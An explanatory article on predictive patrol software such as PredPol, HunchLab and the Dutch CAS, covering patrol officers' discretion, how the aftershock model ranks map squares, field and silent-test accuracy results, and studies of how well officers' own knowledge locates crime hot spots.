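# When police officers should override a predictive patrol recommendation

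## Patrol discretion and computer-made patrol recommendations

Predictive patrol software forecasts where and when crime is likely and recommends places for police officers to patrol. A patrol recommendation is usually a prediction box, a small square on a map, often about 150 metres a side, with a time window. American police departments began using such software in the early 2010s, and forces in Europe and elsewhere bought or built their own.

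The software works from records, but officers have other sources of information. They may know that a bar has closed, or that a caretaker keeps finding forced locks in the same garage block. This information is sometimes better than the forecast, though officers can also wrongly believe that it is. An officer overrides a recommendation by deciding, for a reason, not to follow it. Patrol officers have a great deal of freedom over where they drive, so whether overrides do good or harm matters in practice.

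### How a patrol shift works

Most patrol officers spend a shift in a car within a set area. When someone phones the police, a dispatcher chooses a car and sends it by radio, and the officer cannot choose where to go until the call is over. Between calls, officers have uncommitted time, when they can choose where to patrol. This may last a few minutes on a busy afternoon or an hour or more before dawn, and a new call can end it at any point.

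In *Managing Police Patrol Time*, Famega, Frank and Mazerolle (2005) analysed 1,304 hours that observers spent with Baltimore patrol officers in 1999, over 163 shifts. On average, officers spent more than 75 per cent of a shift on something other than dispatched calls. Supervisors, other officers and members of the public directed only 6 per cent of that unassigned time. In an eight-hour shift, officers would therefore have more than six hours without a dispatched call, and others would direct a little over twenty minutes of it. Sergeants' instructions tended to be vague and had little to do with any crime strategy.

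Six hours overstates how much time officers have free, since it includes paperwork and meals, and the figures are old and come from one city. Verlaan (2025), in *Re-evaluating Reactive Policing*, puts reactive work at around half of what police departments do, though that includes investigation as well as answering calls. Even if calls took half of a patrol officer's day, several hours would remain. Formally, a sergeant or commander decides how officers use those hours, but in Baltimore officers mostly decided for themselves.

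### Discretion and its dangers

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term street-level bureaucrats for police officers, teachers, social workers and others who meet the public face to face and have to fit general rules to particular cases. *'Just like I thought'*, a 2023 article on Dutch police officers by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, adopts a definition of their discretion as the freedom to decide the kind, amount and quality of sanctions and rewards when carrying out a policy. Patrol fits this definition a little oddly because driving down one street instead of another punishes nobody, but police presence can work as a sanction or a reward. A shopkeeper who has just had a break-in wants the police car outside, while a teenager whom officers have already stopped twice that month probably doesn't.

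The argument for discretion is that rules rarely fit local circumstances, so someone has to adapt them. Discretion lets officers use experience, sympathy and local knowledge, which is what they learn about people, places and routines by working in an area. The argument against it is that officers act on partial information and their own ideas of what is fair. Selten and colleagues note that researchers have linked this to discriminatory decisions, wasted effort, unlawful conduct and even corruption.

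Those dangers are a large part of the argument for software, because a forecast applies the same rule to every square on the map every night, whoever is on shift. One objection is that no model can include everything relevant to a particular case, which is why public bodies often treat the output of such systems as advice and leave the decision to a person. An officer who overrides a patrol recommendation is therefore using the discretion that the software was meant to narrow, and may be using it well or badly.

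### From the sergeant's hunch to the prediction box

Place-based prediction estimates the risk of crime at a location over a coming period. It draws on environmental criminology, whose central finding is that crime clusters in particular places, or hot spots, partly because of what those places are like. Person-based prediction scores individuals instead. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for example, ranked people by their risk of committing gun violence or falling victim to it. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) treats such lists separately. Officers face a choice between following a patrol recommendation and going elsewhere only with place-based prediction, because it gives them a location to patrol rather than a list of names.

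At the workshop behind the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the criminologist and former police officer Jerry Ratcliffe said that before police had prediction software, a sergeant would send extra officers to areas that seemed crime-prone. He argued that critics should compare an algorithm with this practice, which was opaque and had its own biases, rather than with an ideal. The same comparison applies to overrides, because an officer who skips the recommended area for somewhere that seems riskier is replacing the software's forecast with one in their own head.

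Once police departments kept crime records electronically, they could plot them on maps. Hot spot mapping spread with Compstat, a management process in which police commanders answer for the crime figures in their areas. The book chapter *Infrastructure shortcuts* traces place-based prediction to these two developments. A hot spot map shows where crime has concentrated in the past. Predictive software also forecasts where crime is likely during the next shift or week, so the areas it marks can change from one forecast to the next.

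PredPol, the best-known of these tools, borrowed the idea of aftershocks from seismology. Some property crimes follow a similar pattern. A burglary raises the risk of another nearby soon afterwards, perhaps because the same burglars return or because the street is easy to burgle. Los Angeles began using PredPol in 2011. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will occur*, the software used ten years of crime records to generate ten boxes, each about 500 feet (150 metres) a side, where it predicted property crime in the next 12 hours. HunchLab, from the Philadelphia firm Azavea, was one of a broader type of tool that also considered the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and suggested how police might respond.

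The Dutch police built their own system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). Its developer, a data scientist who had come from marketing, modelled it on PredPol. In *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018) followed its spread from one district in 2013 to more than 90 stations by the end of 2017, and then to the whole country. CAS divided the Netherlands into squares of 125 metres a side and coloured the riskier ones on a map. However such systems calculate risk, their output looks much the same to a patrol officer.

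### Withdrawals

By 2019 many American police departments had dropped PredPol. According to the Los Angeles Times, they had concluded that it did not reduce crime and essentially repeated what officers on patrol were already finding out. If the software recommends places officers already know to patrol, they have little to override and the department has little reason to keep paying for it. The software can improve on officers' choices only where the two disagree, which is also where officers have the most reason to ignore it.

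In Los Angeles, critics said that PredPol sent heavier policing into Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but the police chief, Michel Moore, disputed this. An inspector general's review in March 2019 could not determine whether the program had helped reduce crime. The department stopped using it in April 2020. Moore's memo, which BuzzFeed News quoted, attributed the decision to the city's finances during the pandemic rather than to activists' concerns. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reports that Moore put the projected cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

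NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, reports that Hagerstown cancelled its subscription in 2018 after a study found that crimes people reported at a police station were distorting the predictions. Pittsburgh suspended its program in June 2020, New Orleans banned predictive policing that December, and Oakland followed in January 2021.

CAS lasted longer, until December 2025 according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. In March 2026, the justice minister wrote in answers to parliament that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear, its criteria no longer met current standards, and repairing it would take more effort than it was worth (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). Both Los Angeles and the Dutch police had trouble showing what the forecasts were good for,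 but neither stopped using them because somebody had shown them to be wrong.

### What police use in 2026

Speakers at the National Academies workshop noted that police now rarely use the term "predictive policing", but that predictive functions have become part of everyday police software. For example, the company now called SoundThinking bought HunchLab in 2018, and the product is now called ResourceRouter. ShotSpotter's *Smarter Patrol Starts Here*, from the same company, advertises patrol assignments for each shift and beat that specify where to go, when, and how long to stay. Wahl's *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* (2025) summarises research for the civil liberties group Statewatch on the systems used in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, including location-focused ones.

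In November 2026, Dubai Police demonstrated one of the newer examples, the Smart Security Mapping Platform, at a summit in the city. The platform is about seven years old, but Gulf News (2026) reported that its automated recommendations for patrol routes and positions had been added only days earlier. The platform also identifies places with repeated offences so that commanders can plan extra patrols there. It uses incident patterns, population density and traffic density to assess patrol coverage, according to the Khaleej Times' *AI maps guide Dubai Police patrols to emergencies, help redistribute coverage* (2026).

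Much of this has a different purpose from PredPol's. Dubai's police want a car to reach an emergency within three minutes, so a good place to wait may be a junction with fast roads and no crime. An officer who leaves that junction makes somebody wait longer for help, whereas leaving a prediction box gives up some possible deterrence. Both newspapers reported on a demonstration by the police's own developers, and neither gave figures on how often officers take up the suggested positions.

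### Three strengths of direction

Departments also differ in how hard they push officers to follow a recommendation. In the weakest form, a sergeant shows the map at roll call, the briefing that opens a shift, and officers decide what to do with it. In a stronger form, the department asks officers to visit the box when they are free. They are expected to spend some of their uncommitted time there, but calls come first and they choose when to go. In the strongest form, the department assigns a car to the box, and patrolling it is the crew's job for the period. A Philadelphia trial tested the weakest and strongest forms. Officers in some areas only knew about the predictions, while other areas had dedicated cars, marked or unmarked.

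In practice, the line between a request and an order is not always clear. *What is ResourceRouter?*, an article in the Massachusetts newsletter Worcester Sucks, quotes a police report that requires officers to leave their vehicles and walk foot beats within 20 routes suggested by the software. The officers still seem to have some choice within those routes. In an endorsement on SoundThinking's page, a police chief in South Bend, Indiana, praises supervisors' ability to watch in real time whether officers complete their directed patrols. Such monitoring makes a request feel much more like an order.

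How serious an override is depends on how firmly the officer was directed. An officer who was shown a map at roll call and patrols elsewhere has only disagreed with a forecast. An officer who has free time but declines a request to patrol a recommended area owes the sergeant a reason. A car crew that leaves its assigned box has abandoned a post, and would normally need permission first.

### Override and non-compliance

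Officers often miss a recommended patrol box without disagreeing with the recommendation. Non-compliance means not following a recommendation for any reason other than a deliberate, reasoned decision. The officer may have been answering a radio call, forgotten the recommendation, or not cared about it. Non-compliance and deliberate decisions are hard to tell apart in police data because departments mostly have location logs, which record where each car was.

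Suppose the software recommends patrolling a row of shops from eight to ten every evening. On Monday the officer deliberately parks by a garage block four streets away instead, because its caretaker has found forced locks two nights running. On Tuesday a road collision keeps the officer busy until after ten. On Wednesday the officer forgets the recommendation. The log shows zero minutes at the shops for all three evenings, but only Monday's absence was an override. Dispatch records would explain Tuesday, but the only way to distinguish Monday from Wednesday is to ask the officer whether the absence was deliberate.

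The log can also overcount patrols. A car that spends fifteen minutes in the box while its driver types a report about something else will count as a completed patrol.

Los Angeles police had difficulty even measuring how much time officers spent in the prediction boxes. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reported that the 2019 review found the department's data on dosage, the amount of patrol time a place receives, too vague. Later that year, the department announced that officers would stop logging their time in the boxes. Any figure for how often officers "ignored" a system like this one combines cases where they chose not to follow a recommendation with cases where they were too busy to go, in unknown proportions.

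### Overrides before the briefing

An officer at roll call may never see the model's output. Under CAS, staff at each police team's information hub combined the output with other police information, such as what neighbourhood officers had passed on, and wrote a deployment recommendation. The Algorithm Register gives a sensible reason for this step, which is that CAS relied on reports from citizens and a place without reports may still need police. But an analyst who drops a square from the list at this stage is still overriding the model, as is an officer who drives past a recommended square.

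Waardenburg and colleagues watched this happen over 23 months of fieldwork in a large Dutch city. Managers had brought in "intelligence officers" to explain the algorithm's output to the police. These officers relied so much on their own expertise to interpret it that they began to steer police action by their own judgement. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a later account of the research by the same three researchers, describes them as eventually substituting their judgement for the predictions. The police who received the advice thought they were following the algorithm rather than a colleague's judgement, and they came to believe more firmly that algorithmic decisions were superior.

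Commanders can influence recommendations before the software makes them. SoundThinking lets a department choose which crimes ResourceRouter forecasts, and in larger agencies each district can set its own priorities. A commander who leaves out car theft will get different boxes from one who includes it. This choice can keep a patrol car off a street as effectively as an override, though it isn't strictly an override because no recommendation exists yet. An officer who then rejects the area named at roll call may be disagreeing with the model's forecast, the analyst's edits, or the commander's choice of crimes.

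## How a model chooses places to patrol and how often it is right

PredPol grew out of a statistical model in which each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crime nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) described a simple version in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* and tested it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England.

### From crime reports to twenty boxes

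The model works on a grid of 150-metre squares, a size Mohler and colleagues chose because it matched a city block in Foothill, one of the Los Angeles divisions in the trial. Once an hour, software on the police records server sends the date, time, address and type of each new crime report. At 4 a.m. every day, the model uses the previous 365 days of reports to score every square for the coming shifts, which usually last 12 hours. The 20 squares with the highest scores in each division become that shift's prediction boxes, and a commander prints the map for roll call. In Los Angeles, the forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

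Each score is an expected rate of crime:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

- $\lambda_n(t)$ is the expected rate in square $n$ at time $t$, in crimes per day.
- $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate, which stays constant between recalculations. A square with a lot of crime over the year has a high one.
- $t_n^i$ is the time of an earlier crime in the square, so $t - t_n^i$ is the number of days since then. The sum adds one boost for each earlier crime.
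- $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- $\omega$ determines how fast the boost fades. If it is 0.1 per day, the boost shrinks by about a tenth every day.

Crime records do not show which burglaries set off others, so the model estimates this. It starts with guessed values and uses them to calculate, for each crime, the probability that it belongs to the background and the probability that each earlier crime in the square triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. A square with ten crimes in the year, each 80 per cent likely to be background, would get a background rate of eight crimes a year.

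### Two squares compared

This example uses two squares with invented histories, with θ set at 0.3 and ω at 0.1. The first square is a row of shops with a background rate of 12 crimes a year, or 0.0329 a day, and its last crime was 40 days ago. The second is a street of houses with a background rate of two crimes a year, or 0.0055 a day, but it had burglaries yesterday and three days ago. The boost from each crime starts at 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 a day.

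Shops: 0.0329 + 0.03 × e^(−4) = 0.0334 crimes a day

Houses: 0.0055 + 0.03 × (e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.3)) = 0.0549 crimes a day

The houses rank higher today. If neither square has another crime for a week, the houses' score drops to 0.0300, while the shops stay at about 0.033 and move back ahead. The aftershock model combines last week's crimes, which alone would have put the houses first, with the whole year's, which would have put the shops first.

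The printed map shows only the boxes, so an officer cannot see whether a square was chosen because of a bad year or a bad week. The model may not separate the two very well either. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, showed that lasting features of a place are easy to confuse with aftershocks. A street with weak back doors will have repeated burglaries, and the second can look like an aftershock of the first even if the burglars were unconnected. Giving each square its own background rate should help, though most squares have very few crimes in a year to estimate it from. The difference matters for patrols because the risk from an aftershock fades within weeks, while the risk from weak doors lasts until somebody replaces them.

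### What the formula leaves out

The model's only inputs are reported crimes. According to US Bureau of Justice Statistics figures in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), victims and witnesses reported less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022. If residents of one estate report most burglaries and residents of another report few, the first estate will get higher scores even when both have the same number of burglaries. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) addresses this problem for aftershock models, drawing on work about Bogotá, where reporting rates differ between districts.

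Things that only officers hear about, such as a fight that broke up before anyone phoned, never reach the model either.

Changes on the street affect the model's predictions late or not at all. Because the calculation ran at four in the morning, a burglary reported at nine could not affect that night's boxes. If thieves used to break into cars outside a bar that closed last week, the bar's square keeps most of its background rate, which falls only as the old reports drop out of the 365-day window. The formula does not account for a street market or a power cut this evening.

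### What HunchLab adds

HunchLab can fill some of these gaps. *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response*, written for New York's police by HunchLab's developer, Azavea, lists the data a department can add to crime records and the calendar: bars, schools, transit stops, weather, where known offenders are concentrated, and GPS records of where police cars have been. The software uses these data to calculate variables such as the distance from each square to the nearest bar. It represents aftershocks, which criminologists call near repeats, by the time since the last crime in the square.

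HunchLab then builds decision trees. The first tree might separate squares that had a crime in the past year from those that did not, then split each group by whether there was a crime last week. The next tree focuses on the cases the first got wrong, and this repeats for several hundred rounds. The trees can represent combinations, such as assaults near bars on Friday evenings, that the aftershock formula cannot. A final step turns the result into an expected number of crimes for each square and period.

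HunchLab ranks places by weighted risk, which an officer might not notice from the map. The department sets the weights based on how much more it values preventing a robbery than a burglary, and how much it thinks patrol can do about each. One box can therefore rank above another where crime is more likely, because the crime predicted in the first box is worse or easier for a patrol to prevent.

The extra data may not improve the forecasts much. At the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe described a Swedish study in which adding features of places and social characteristics made predictions more accurate, but past crimes alone already predicted very well. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), which assessed several products for London's Metropolitan Police, warns against assuming that a complex method is accurate.

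### The silent tests

A forecast is hard to check once officers act on it, because a patrol may prevent the crime that would have proved the forecast right and may also change what enters the crime records. In a silent test, researchers make forecasts but do not show them to officers. Mohler and colleagues ran one over 58 days in early 2013 in two Kent divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, a random draw each day determined whether officers received the model's map or a crime analyst's, and the researchers scored the map that officers did not receive. This gave them 117 days of silent testing for each type of map.

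The analysts had substantial advantages. Kent's analysts spent three to four hours a day placing 80 boxes, mainly using information about where prolific offenders and their associates lived and worked. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day on crime maps and recent reports, and tended to put boxes where crimes had clustered over the past week.

| Division | Crimes inside the model's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Ratio of the two rates |
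|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 2.2 |

The model's capture rate, the share of all crimes that happened inside the predicted boxes, was 1.4 to 2.2 times the analysts'. Even at the highest capture rate, nine in ten crimes happened outside the boxes, but the boxes covered only 0.11 per cent of Maidstone and 1.32 per cent of Southwest.

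To allow for this, researchers divide the share of crime by the share of land, which gives the predictive accuracy index. The model scored 85 in Maidstone and 3.5 in Southwest, but these scores can't be compared directly because Maidstone covers 393 square kilometres and Southwest 34. A forecaster can easily score well in a large area by avoiding the places where hardly anything happens. The index is therefore useful mainly for comparing two methods in the same place.

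The analysts may also have been a weak benchmark. When Mohler and colleagues counted the crimes in each square over the previous seven days and boxed the squares with the most, their boxes captured 38 crimes in Maidstone, 20 in Sevenoaks and 27 in Southwest, about as many as the analysts' boxes did. Depending on the division, between 8 and 19 per cent of the analysts' boxes were in squares that had no crime throughout the trial.

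The accuracy comparison did not include a plain map of the whole year's crimes, which would have used the same data as the model. This is a serious omission because the model's boxes in Southwest hardly moved. On average, 97 per cent of them reappeared the next day and 62 per cent were still there a month later, against 27 and 3 per cent of the analyst's boxes. Much of the model's advantage may have come from using a full year of data, and rather little from modelling aftershocks.

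In the Kent test, the model did better than an analyst who knew about offenders, which the model did not, so inside information does not always beat a formula. But placing 80 boxes every day is a different job from overriding one of them, and the test did not cover an officer with fresh information about a particular street.

### 510 days in the field

The field trial ran in Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the model and an analyst each produced a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps differed only in where the boxes were, and the officers on patrol did not know that there were two sources. Commanders asked officers to spend their available time in the boxes and let them choose their tactics. The average visit to a box lasted 20 minutes.

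On days with the model's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime across the division. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent of the 58 a week that Mohler and colleagues estimated would occur with no patrol in the boxes. On days with the analysts' maps, the estimated effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

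The 7.4 per cent reduction is a comparison with no patrol in the boxes, and it comes from fitting a line through days with more and less patrol. It is often misread as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme reviews, presents it that way and rates the programme "Promising". The researchers randomised the maps but could not randomise how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers have more time for the boxes when few calls come in, and those days may have little crime anyway, so some of the relationship between patrol and crime could appear even if the patrols prevented nothing.

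The trial is even weaker evidence that the model's map prevented more crime than the analysts'. The two estimated effects differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.67 if the estimates are independent, so chance could easily explain the gap. In the Foothill division, where each map was used for 62 days, there were 346 crimes on the model's days and 347 on the analyst's.

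The paper also discloses a commercial interest. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three more of the seven authors sat on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, from the American think tank R Street, says this conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the result. It contrasts the trial with a randomised test of another predictive model in Shreveport, Louisiana, where the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime. The silent tests seem more trustworthy than the crime reduction, because counting crimes inside boxes involves fewer analytical choices.

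### The Plainfield check

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid for PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) but said they had never used it to direct patrols. This allowed an unplanned test of forecasts that had not guided patrols. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018, all for boxes that no officer had visited, with reported crimes of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. The Markup's journalists drew the boxes slightly larger than the company did, which favoured the software.

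Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under half a per cent, matched a crime. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 per cent for burglary.

This figure uses a different measure from the Los Angeles and Kent results, although it sounds far worse. The Markup's headline figure is a hit rate, the share of boxes that had a crime, while Mohler and colleagues reported the share of crimes that fell in a box. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in the period, so even a perfect forecaster placing 23,631 boxes would have had a hit rate of about 1.4 per cent, or a little more where boxes overlapped.

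The Markup also calculated the capture rate and found that the software had correctly forecast 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 per cent, slightly above the best result in the silent tests. In Southwest, the model placed about 4,680 boxes over 117 days and captured 46 crimes, so only about one box in a hundred had a crime.

It is hard to say whether 10 per cent was good for Plainfield without knowing how many crimes the same number of randomly placed boxes would have caught. The Markup describes the forecasts as only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but doesn't give a figure for random placement. It also regards the capture rate as less useful than the hit rate, because officers have to visit a box before anything has happened. That is a fair point about police time, since at Plainfield's hit rate officers would have had to visit more than 200 boxes for each one where a crime was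 going to happen.

Part of the problem was that the software produced about 80 forecasts a day for a handful of crime types, in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in one day. The company had warned police in Elgin, Illinois, that the product might not be very effective where there was little crime.

### Accuracy studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still involve a trade-off between predicting more crimes and marking fewer places. Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, trained a neural network on crime records, census data and people's movements in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. The network forecast whether a crime would occur in the next 12 hours in each cell of 0.2 square kilometres, roughly nine times the area of a prediction box.

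The network identified more than 65 per cent of the cells that later had a crime. Two simpler methods, logistic regression and a random forest, identified fewer than 30 per cent. But fewer than one in ten of the network's positive forecasts were correct, so it marked more than six cells for every cell that had a crime. When Albors Zumel and colleagues also counted a forecast as correct if the crime happened in an adjoining cell, about half were correct. An officer could walk to the next cell in five to eight minutes, so a near miss has some value for a patrol. These figures cannot be compared with those from Kent, because the network could mark any number of cells, whereas the aftershock model was limited to 20 boxes. The study did not test aftershock models.

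*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) ran the 2015 aftershock model on Baltimore's crime records for 300 simulated days. It compared the model with a density map of the past month's crimes and with a year-long density map, which the Los Angeles and Kent trials did not include. The eight scenarios varied in the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether they included reports from the public. The study measured accuracy as the share of crimes that the simulated officers detected.

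Averaged over the whole run, the aftershock model was the most accurate in seven of the eight scenarios, and the month-long map was the least accurate in six. By the last day, though, the year-long map was ahead in six. Modelling aftershocks seems to improve on using a year of records alone, but the advantage may not last once the officers' own detections enter the data. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the simulation gave each officer a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, far higher than real officers have.

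### Why the top box is usually quiet

The square that a model correctly ranks as riskiest may still be unlikely to have a crime on a given night. In the example above, the street of houses had a rate of 0.055 crimes a day, or about 0.027 over a 12-hour shift, which is a chance of just under 3 per cent. The street could be the top box in the division and have no crime on 97 shifts out of 100. Azavea told New York's police that a typical forecast might be 0.05 burglaries, and that in a small square over a few hours, no crime is almost always more likely than a crime. The forecast is useful for judging which of two places is more likely to have a crime.

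The actual rates are even lower. In Southwest, crimes occurred in about 1 per cent of the model's boxes, compared with 0.4 per cent of the analyst's and perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of boxes chosen at random. The difference between 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent is large for a commander who places thousands of boxes a year, but an officer driving through a few of them would not notice it.

Officers also see only a fraction of each shift. At the model's estimated risk of 2.7 per cent per shift, an officer who spends 20 minutes of the 12 hours on the street of houses has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being there when a crime happens. Crime reports for the whole shift are better evidence, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose an officer believes the true risk is 0.5 per cent per shift. Ten shifts in a row without a crime would have a 95 per cent chance of happening if the officer is right and a 76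 per cent chance if the model is, so such a run would hardly help in choosing between them. The run would have to last about a hundred shifts, with the risk unchanged throughout, to be ten times as likely under the officer's estimate as under the model's.

In the Philadelphia trial, property crime was 31 per cent lower where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that this reduction amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled grids.

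A single crime in a predicted box is poor evidence that the model works. Geolitica's website carried an endorsement from a Plainfield police sergeant about a restaurant robbery ten feet from a prediction. A captain in the same department told The Markup that he was not familiar with the incident. With about 80 boxes a day, some crimes were bound to happen in or near one.

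## What officers know about their areas and how accurate it is

A crime forecast represents a street corner by its past offences. An officer who has worked the area for a few years knows who stands there and when, which of them will talk and which will walk off when a police car slows down, and why this corner has fights on Fridays while the one opposite, with the same kind of shop, has none. Policing scholars consider this knowledge part of the craft of patrol. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, examines how that craft fits with prediction software, using notes from researchers who rode with officers assigned to squares where the software predicted crime. In a conference paper, Fisher, Ratcliffe and Taylor reported that some officers did not believe new technology could match "old knowledge".

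Much of what officers know about their areas isn't about where crime happens. Knowing that a man calms down when his sister arrives, for example, helps officers at his home but doesn't help them choose which street to patrol. But officers also claim to know where crime happens. British police have an old saying that a "good copper knows where the crime is happening", and researchers can check that claim against crime records.

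### Ten streets from memory

Sutherland and Mueller-Johnson (2019), in *Evidence vs. Professional Judgment in Ranking "Power Few" Crime Targets*, tested 123 front-line officers and community support officers in Cambridgeshire, England. Sutherland, a senior officer in the force, ran the test at shift briefings, and it took about 15 minutes. Officers first rated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how confident they were that they could identify the worst streets in their area. They then listed the ten streets with the most crime and the ten with the most harm, without maps, computers or help from each other. The researchers measured harm, meaning the seriousness of the crimes, by the days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend for a first offender.

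Officers correctly named 23 per cent of the ten streets with the most crime in three years of records, or between two and three streets each. They named 26 per cent of the ten streets with the most harm. No one named more than six streets correctly on either list. Community support officers did slightly better, at 30 per cent for crime and 35 per cent for harm, but only 14 of them took part. About 40 of the 123 participants named offenders instead of streets, so the street results come from roughly 85 people.

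More experienced officers were no more accurate. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, accuracy had a correlation of 0.05 with length of service and −0.10 with time spent working in the area. Confident officers did no better than doubtful ones. A sergeant in Cambridgeshire therefore could not have judged an officer's hunch about a street by how long the officer had worked there or how sure they sounded, although sergeants would naturally consider both.

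Urban officers did better than semi-rural officers, naming 27 per cent of the high-crime streets against 17 per cent, and 35 per cent of the high-harm streets against 16 per cent. Semi-rural officers covered market towns and many villages, so they probably saw any one street less often.

Even so, two or three correct streets per list shows real knowledge. In an area with 1,000 streets, somebody guessing at random would get about one street right for every ten lists they made. The scoring was also harsh, because a near miss counted for nothing. Officers in Peterborough, for example, kept naming Crabtree, a group of residential cul-de-sacs that share one street name. Crabtree had 186 recorded crimes in three years, including burglaries, serious assaults and damage to cars, but ranked only 44th for the number of crimes and 48th for harm.

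Sutherland and Mueller-Johnson could not establish why officers thought of Crabtree so often. They suggest that officers may go to more calls in residential streets, or remember householders better than the shops and bars where much of the crime on busier streets happens. An officer who chose to patrol Crabtree would have been in a place with plenty of crime, but 43 streets had more.

### Areas that officers drew for patrol

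Officers in the north-west of Northern Ireland routinely marked places for extra patrol by drawing areas of any shape, called Waymarkers, on a map in their software. A Waymarker usually lasted about four weeks. In *Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland*, Macbeth (2015) compared the 79 Waymarkers from 2014 with that year's records of crime and antisocial behaviour, using street segments (stretches of road between two junctions). A segment counted as hot if its total was more than one standard deviation above the average for segments with any crime.

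The Waymarkers covered 4,070 segments, of which only 99 were hot, so more than 97 per cent were false positives. They also missed 164 of the 263 hot segments, or 62 per cent. *Place-based Statistical Versus Clinical Predictions of Crime Hot Spots and Harm Locations* (Macbeth and Ariel, 2017), the published version of the research, calls Waymarkers "nearly always misplaced".

The false positive rate of 97 per cent is high mainly because only 263 segments were hot. Waymarkers covering 4,070 segments would have had at least 93 per cent false positives even if they had included every hot one. Randomly drawn areas of the same total size would have included about 56 hot segments, so the officers' 99 was clearly better than chance. The odds ratio of 2.3 that Macbeth reports also counts in the officers' favour, because it means that the odds of being inside a Waymarker were 2.3 times as high for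 a hot segment as for any other. Macbeth misreads it as meaning that officers picked wrong streets more than twice as often as right ones.

Officers marked about a fifth of all the segments in the region but left out most of the hot ones. In Londonderry, where more than half the crime happened, they did no better than chance, with Waymarkers covering 21 per cent of the city's segments and 18 per cent of its hot ones.

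Officers also weren't always trying to mark the streets with the most crime that year. They drew 35 of the 79 Waymarkers for general concerns, such as road accidents, drugs and the security situation. A problem that lasted four weeks may also not show up in an annual total. The 27 Waymarkers for antisocial behaviour are a better test, because Macbeth could compare them with records of the same problem. They covered 3 per cent of segments but included about 16 per cent of the hot spots for antisocial behaviour. The 12 for home burglary included one of the 21 burglary hot spots, about as many as expected by chance.

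### Why officers know some crimes better than others

Police officers in Nottinghamshire knew the hot spots for home burglary better than those for two other types of crime. Ratcliffe and McCullagh, in *Chasing Ghosts?* (2001), gave 65 patrol officers maps of their own subdivision and asked them to mark the hot spots for each type. They used a computer to find areas where recorded crime was significantly concentrated, and counted how many of the officers' marks fell inside those areas.

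| Type of crime | Officers' marks inside a hot spot | Share of the subdivision that was a hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Home burglary | 62–91% | 12–18% |
| Other burglary | 37–46% | 7–19% |
| Vehicle crime | 41–60% | 7–25% |

The ranges cover three subdivisions. The last column shows roughly how often marks placed at random would have been right. Officers did better than chance for every type of crime, usually by a wide margin. They may have been more accurate than the table shows, because Ratcliffe and McCullagh asked about the winter of 1997–98 but the latest complete records they could get ended in April 1997, though officers in the follow-up discussions did not think that crime had moved in the meantime.

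Scale probably explains the difference from Northern Ireland. In two of the Nottinghamshire subdivisions, the burglary hot spot was a single zone covering more than a tenth of the area. An officer can know which estate has the burglaries without knowing which street will have the next one. In Northern Ireland, a street's burglary total in one year did not predict its total in the next. A prediction box is much closer in size to a street than to an estate, so officers who know their estates well could still judge a box poorly.

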